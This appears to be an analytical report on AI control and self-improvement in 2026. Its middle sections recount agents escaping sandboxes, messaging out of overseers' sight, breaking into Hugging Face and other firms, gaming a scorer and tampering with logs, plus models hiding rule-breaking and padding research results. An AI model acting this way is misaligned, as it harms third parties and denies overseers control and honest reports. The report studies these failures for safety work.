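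A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it, and Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an audit, and a judge then scores how far an internal sign of test awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. Suspecting a test would do no harm if the model acted the same way regardless, as Anthropic's written principles ask Claude to do.

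Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of runs. Evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour. Only about 40 of those runs are informative, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the model misbehaves less than about 7% of the time when it does not suspect a test. If all 1,000 runs were informative, the limit would be 0.3%. No one has shown that any current model behaves like this. But unless evaluators can measure how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, they cannot say how much to discount a good result.

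Bad test results should be discounted much less than good ones. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems in one of AISI's tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

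### Is practical experience enough?

The best reply is that long experience can substitute for a theory. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthesia since the 1840s without a settled theory of how it works, and aircraft designers test models in wind tunnels because the equations for turbulent air are too hard to solve exactly. Both rely on a long record of trials under known conditions. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use every week. This seems right for most everyday uses, because failures are frequent enough to study and usually small enough to fix.

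The reply depends on some conditions. The trials must resemble the eventual use, and the thing being tested must not behave differently because it is being tested. It must stay the same long enough for people to gain experience with it, and they must be able to survive its failures in order to learn from them. An anaesthetic meets these conditions fairly well. Patients react to it in much the same way in a trial as in ordinary surgery, the drug stays the same from year to year, and doctors can still change the dose after a patient dies.

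A frontier agent's past behaviour is a limited guide to its future behaviour, because people constantly give it new tools and tasks, it may recognise a test, and a successor replaces it within months. Self-improving AI would shorten that period further. Anthropic nevertheless relies partly on experience to argue that its models are safe enough. Its *Risk Report* cites the company's record with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The report also lists limitations, including that the models might be concealing abilities and might recognise tests more often than the company believes. How far the record applies to the next model depends on how well developers can control their current ones.

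## How reliably can today's AI systems be controlled?

Developers control their AI systems partly by training them to behave well. They also use safeguards to limit the damage if that fails: isolating the systems, monitoring them and being able to stop them. In 2026 several developers tested their most capable models with some of those safeguards missing or faulty, and AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Newer models do much better on tests of the same behaviour, but researchers disagree about how much of the improvement will carry over to new situations.

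### The OpenAI incident, May to July 2026

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training tasks, each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox with no internet access and no way to contact other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note there on 12 May asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and left their own, turning the service into a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service, and a month later agents gained administrator rights over it.

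An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but nobody stopped the runs. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, so cybersecurity evaluations resumed after the repairs.

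By 8 July, agents in one of those evaluations had regained internet access and set up a second board. Their tasks were to break into test software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some looked for the answers online instead, first on another company's cloud platform and then at Hugging Face, which they broke into on 11 July. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network again and eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

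Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and about seven weeks after OpenAI employees first saw agents doing things they were not supposed to do. Staff then began to stop the evaluation runs. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and made it public on 21 July. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved and delayed some of its training.

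Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. The researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of them, Redwood's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a cheat for the whole evaluation. They spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

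### Why the agents did it

The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The experts who built the evaluation had suspected that a few tasks were impossible. The models reached the same conclusion, which appears to have motivated them to cheat, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

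Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the scorer would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

Training probably made this more likely. During one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training, which OpenAI thinks was a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend.

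Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One stopped for that reason, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, because it took the message as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected on ethical grounds. Most of these agents ran on the same model, so agents with the same training behaved very differently after reading different messages.

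OpenAI had also run these evaluations without most of the protections that its customers' systems have. In later tests, the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is a better guide to how they would handle a repeat of this incident than a different one.

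### What the UN panel concluded

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, and Yoshua Bengio is co-chair. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue that goal and operated in an environment that let it do so. He says all three conditions had now come together in a real system.

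The panel's default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are lagging behind capabilities. Its more serious concern is that today's training can give agents unintended goals, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide it. More capable agents might also understand their safeguards and plan accordingly. The panel therefore concludes that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

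This conclusion is modest and hard to dispute, because OpenAI was lucky in some respects. For example, the agents were after nothing more valuable than test answers. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The press release adds that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which seems too strong a lesson to draw from a case in which most of OpenAI's safeguards were not running.

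### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs from its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

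All four happened in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models then behaved in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
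- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, realised that they were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

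In July Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It had since rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

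Anthropic now describes the models as reckless and says their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Even the research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

The lack of concealment is a real difference from the OpenAI case, but it does not hold for every Claude model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how the earlier Mythos Preview broke rules and tried to hide it, although it was still working on the task a user had given it. In a separate case, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems during an AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*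 (2026).

Similar incidents have happened at other developers. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. METR had already documented dozens of lesser-known incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

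### How often models cheat or cross boundaries

Incidents are a poor measure of how often models misbehave. The first three that Anthropic found involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But few of those runs can have offered the same opportunity to misbehave. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The recorded rate was therefore low largely because such opportunities were rare.

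Three recent tests measure how often models misbehave when given the opportunity. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results for cheating across 25 scenarios. Help Net Security reported in November on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox that the testers had deliberately weakened. The third test is a simulation by Anthropic.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of failures |
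|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | An agent cheats on its task | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Weakened sandbox | The model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 39%, Claude Opus 5.5 3.3%, Claude Mythos 5.2 3.1% |
| Simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident | The model takes a severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5 about 80%, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% |

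These percentages can't be compared across tests, because each depends on how tempting the testers made the situation, but the differences within a test are large. Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary less than a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, a model from earlier the same year. In Gray Swan's results, the best model cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred and the worst cheated in most runs. Google made both the third-best model and the worst. Capable models clearly don't have to cheat often, but customers and criminals can still choose ones that do.

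A low rate of cheating per run may still be too high for a developer that runs many agents. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and each run is independent, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At that rate, about ten of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would cheat. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because agents that can communicate will share a cheat, as OpenAI's did within hours.

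The results for the newest models are also somewhat weaker evidence because these models often suspect they are being tested. In the simulated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### What alignment training carries over

A model trained only to predict text can imitate an honest person or a swindler. Alignment training is meant to make it behave consistently like one decent character. Developers reward good behavior and train the model on text that describes it, but they can cover only a tiny share of the situations the model will encounter, so its reliability depends on how well the training generalizes to the rest.

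In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then gave it fictional dilemmas of its own. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. These findings support teaching models the reasons for good behaviour rather than trying to fix each failure by training on examples of it.

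Reinforcement learning on tasks other than safety can make a model more inclined to do what its grader wants, even when its users or developers want something else. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs". They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions were more likely to side with the grader.

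A model like that behaves well wherever the grader measures the right thing, so it is likely to look well aligned in training. It misbehaves when scoring well differs from doing what its developers intended. The OpenAI agents appeared to behave much like this when they worked at length to satisfy a scoring rule they had only read about. The study used an old model and left out the training meant to correct this tendency, so it cannot show how strong the tendency is in finished products.

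The two companies' investigations also point to different causes. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the behaviour behind its incident. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a root cause. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. OpenAI is now adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

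In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, gave the bleakest recent assessment from inside a developer, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The result with the ethical dilemmas may be compatible with his view, because a dilemma in a story is plainly about ethics, whereas Anthropic's incidents happened in long technical exercises whose goal was to break into something. A model could have learned to be good when a question is obviously moral, but learned much less about noticing when a technical task raises a moral question.

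### The case that control is improving

Many researchers once expected alignment to be much harder than it has been so far. In 2019, prominent scientists were debating whether an AI could be made to understand human values. At the time, systems learned mostly by trial and error in simulated worlds, which contain no values to learn. That question has been largely settled by models that first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, because they understand what people mean by "harmful" or "honest" before anyone trains them to care. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, makes this argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

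He also argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no single new model gives its owner a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Greenblatt, who later investigated the OpenAI incident, says that basic methods of using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones have worked better than he expected.

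They said this before the summer of 2026, but the incidents can be read as supporting them. OpenAI and Anthropic found serious failures, published them and changed their training. Newer models then failed less often, and Anthropic's measure of biased reasoning showed improvement even on test cases the models had not trained on. Ordinary safeguards also appear effective when turned on. Anthropic found that the protections on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents, and that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. The damage was limited, and by mid-September there had been no major case of an AI system intentionally harming people, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026).

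This is a strong case for today's released products, but most of it depends on people noticing a failure, surviving it and correcting it before the next one, and OpenAI's staff took about seven weeks to understand what they had seen. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and believes in improving safeguards step by step, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. The good results so far come from systems whose work people can still mostly check, and Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once models are really superhuman.

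### Engineering failure, early sign or proof?

Among people who agree on the facts of these incidents, some see ordinary engineering failures, others see early signs of loss of control, and others see proof that control is already being lost.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the failure is an ordinary one. They object that the UN panel treated corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and neglected the well-tried remedy of holding companies liable. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) adds that talk of rogue agents attributes human qualities to software and obscures the real issues. Safety engineers take a similar view of accidents in general. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that people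 can lose control of a system even when every component works as intended, if the components interact badly.

Much of the evidence fits this interpretation. OpenAI had monitors that it did not run, and employees saw warning signs that the right people never heard about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says an organisation is in control only if someone there can spot a serious problem, object to a decision, halt the system and undo its effects, and would face consequences for failing to act. By that definition, OpenAI lacked control in June for reasons that had little to do with the nature of AI.

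Bad engineering explains how the agents were able to get out, but not why they did. At Anthropic, the internet connection was open by mistake, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. Some then continued after recognising that the attack was probably unauthorised. Tucker and colleagues are right that the company is responsible, but it would also be responsible for training a misaligned model, so its liability doesn't rule out misalignment as a cause.

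The argument that the incident is an early sign of loss of control rests on that willingness to continue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the incident with a list of indicators of loss of control and finds at least two: the agents acquired resources without authorisation and pursued a goal they had generalised wrongly from their training. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and thinks it might be the last such warning.

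*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the strongest claim in its subtitle, "we are losing control of AI agents", but acknowledges that the incidents did no significant damage. Some of this disagreement is about the definition of loss of control. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and OpenAI's agents arguably met it for several weeks. They did not meet a stricter definition that also requires there to be no clear way to regain control, since OpenAI could stop the runs once it understood what was happening. Several disclosures within a few months do not prove a trend, because the companies had only just started to look for such incidents.

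An attempt to measure how close a model is to loss of control came in November 2026 from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave 13 models a battery of 29 tasks and scored each model on three factors: misaligned motive (M), the capability to do harm (C) and the ability to evade monitoring (E). Then they multiplied the scores:

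Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Because motive, capability and evasion are multiplied, the score is high only when all three are high. If each runs from 0 to 1, a model with 0.5 on all three scores 0.125. A model with 0.9 for motive and capability but 0.1 for evasion scores lower, at 0.081, because a monitor would usually catch it.

The researchers compared the scores with 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it achieved a harmful objective without a monitor detecting it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but it was only 0.57 for particular models in particular scenarios, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting where one will fail. The correlation is partly a result of the test's design, since each scenario combined the same traits that the score measures. Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and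 Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, mainly because it was worse at evading the monitor. Extra training and monitoring aimed at a model's particular weaknesses reduced its failures.

In the OpenAI incident, capability was high and the motive was misaligned but narrow. The agents hardly needed to evade monitoring, because OpenAI was not running the monitors that would have caught them. This supports the engineering explanation for the incident and means that switching the monitors on removes much of the present risk. It is less reassuring about later models. If capability and evasion each doubled, motive would have to fall by three quarters to keep the product of the three unchanged. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox would be more than enough if it carried over to untested situations, but Lindsey doubts that it would.

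## How far has AI come in improving AI?

How fast AI capabilities grow depends partly on how much AI contributes to building its successors. At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose the research questions and judge the answers. The evidence is much weaker on whether AI can take over those tasks too, and whether progress would then keep accelerating.

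### Four meanings of self-improvement

People use the word "self-improvement" for at least four different things, and some of them are old and fairly tame.

A model can learn from its own practice. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, without human games to copy. Reinforcement learning now lets language models do something similar in mathematics and programming. But people design the training method, and becoming much better at Go did not make AlphaGo Zero any better at designing Go programs.

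A model could also learn during use, by working out an unfamiliar task and keeping what it learned. The research group Epoch AI tests for this ability with an obscure game that models are unlikely to know from training. Epoch AI points out that such learning would make dangerous abilities harder to rule out before release, because a model could acquire them afterwards.

Under human direction, AI can do parts of AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments and tracking down faults. Nearly all the data companies have published is about this kind of work.

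Full recursive self-improvement is the most ambitious meaning of "AI improving AI". Anthropic uses the term only for AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, while Fortune (2026) describes it as happening "with little human intervention". Under Fortune's looser definition, a company could announce that it had achieved recursive self-improvement while its staff still chose the direction of research.

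### From Good's paper to the first estimates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the classic argument that AI could improve AI in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

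His argument doesn't settle how fast AI would improve. Each machine may be better at design than the last, but improvements may also get harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, each generation will take longer than the one before. Later writers disagreed enormously about the speed. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and in 2014 Nick Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible. They drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic history because AI had done hardly any AI research that they could study, though it has now done some.

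### What Anthropic reports

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because the system that attributes code to Claude misses some of it. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with the company's best model compared with using no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high, because METR has found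 that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. By August, the company's *Risk Report* described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

These figures get smaller as they get closer to measuring the speed of research itself. Code output rose eightfold, people felt four times as productive, and research moved less than twice as fast as before, even though that last estimate is the most recent.

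Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not show that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is still meaningful, because they all started from the same code and had the same goal.

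Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

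The test favours the model because Anthropic picked moments when the person had erred. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups and researchers erred in one out of five, a model with those scores would have the better idea about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). That is too low to put the model in charge, but it could still be very useful to a researcher who can recognise a good suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is also a real improvement on the harder decisions.

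Anthropic's later figures indicate that its staff are handing larger pieces of work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal and measured whether it had met it. The definition does not specify how often a person may step in.

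People still often intervene when AI agents work on research tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents but don't measure how much useful work the agents do. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish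 in one, or on something nobody needed.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The output grew in every category during the year, including troubleshooting and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

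### Why faster coding does not speed up everything

Computer scientists know that pattern as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made the tasks that take up 90% of AI research time 50 times faster, research overall would become about 8.5 times faster (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50)). The other tasks, which used to take 10% of the time, would then take about 85% of it. Even if AI did its share instantly, research overall would become at most ten times faster.

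The law also explains how Anthropic's figures can all be right. If writing code became eight times faster and nothing else changed, research as a whole would become twice as fast only if coding had been about 57% of the work. Anthropic has already noticed that human review of code is one such bottleneck.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, and researchers can change it. When experiments become cheap, they can run a hundred mediocre ones instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this in a model of AI research as a collection of tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and there is no limit on how much AI labour is available, research capacity can grow to at most this multiple of what people manage alone:

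Ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and the ceiling for α = 0.9 is 10, as in Amdahl's law. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370. In both cases, the tasks that AI cannot do set the limit. Actual capacity would be lower, because nobody has unlimited AI labour. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ, which researchers know only roughly.

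### Independent tests of whole research projects

Outside researchers have tried to find out what those tasks are by giving AI an entire project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so that it could not look up the answers. The agent had six days for each paper, with $3,000 for its own use of AI and further credits for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

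The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the original researchers took, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found, the agents added caveats rather than changing the research. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the projects in OpenAI's own agent software, made nearly all the same mistakes.

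In a narrower test with a numerical score, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI processors. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

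Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score higher by chance, and Fable 5's written reasoning shows that it did this deliberately. Sol left these repeats out of its final report, and Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention. Someone has to check everything a research assistant like that produces, so it saves less time than its output suggests.

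Coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not fully match it. Astra came closest, rebuilding part of the method, but it did not acknowledge its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

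These studies are small, covering three research problems in total, and the reviewers in the Princeton-led study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers. Both tests also set a high standard, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, after months of effort and many failures. Neither study measured how often a good human researcher would succeed in the same few days. The results are good evidence that mid-2026 agents could not replace a strong research team, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an ordinary researcher. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

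The companies' data and the independent tests conflict less than they appear to. Claude did best when it had a fixed goal and quick, automatic feedback, as in the exercise of speeding up training code. In an Anthropic experiment, agents also did well on an alignment problem that had a clear score. The agents failed when they had to decide what would count as a good answer, or notice that a whole approach was not working. Other office work falls in between. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the best models an average score of 65% on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. In an earlier attempt by a colleague to automate his own job, AI had failed every task.

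### When improvement feeds on itself

If AI eventually did all AI research, progress would speed up at first, but it might then either accelerate further or slow down again. Economists model this by holding the number of chips fixed and looking only at improvements in software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more productive ones, which then improve the software further.

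Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given quantity of computing power can do, and let E be all the research effort so far:

S ∝ E^r

The exponent r is the return on research. If doubling all past effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Each doubling of S requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But S has also doubled in the meantime, and with it the amount of research that AI does per day. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore:

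2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.5, the next doubling needs about 1.59 times as much effort, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes about 0.79 times as long. At r = 0.7, it needs about 2.69 times as much effort and takes about 1.35 times as long. A modest difference in r has a large effect after several doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

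| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 13 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 19 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | About 13 months |

When r is above 1, the model gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, which is impossible. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore adds an upper limit on how good software can get and lets r fall as software approaches it. It also models the initial jump in speed, when AI takes over the research, separately from later progress. Its median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times faster, so even with r below 1, progress could be rapid for a while before slowing.

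### What is the value of r?

Forethought estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Its simulations give about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Forethought calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says it does not put much faith in the specific numbers.

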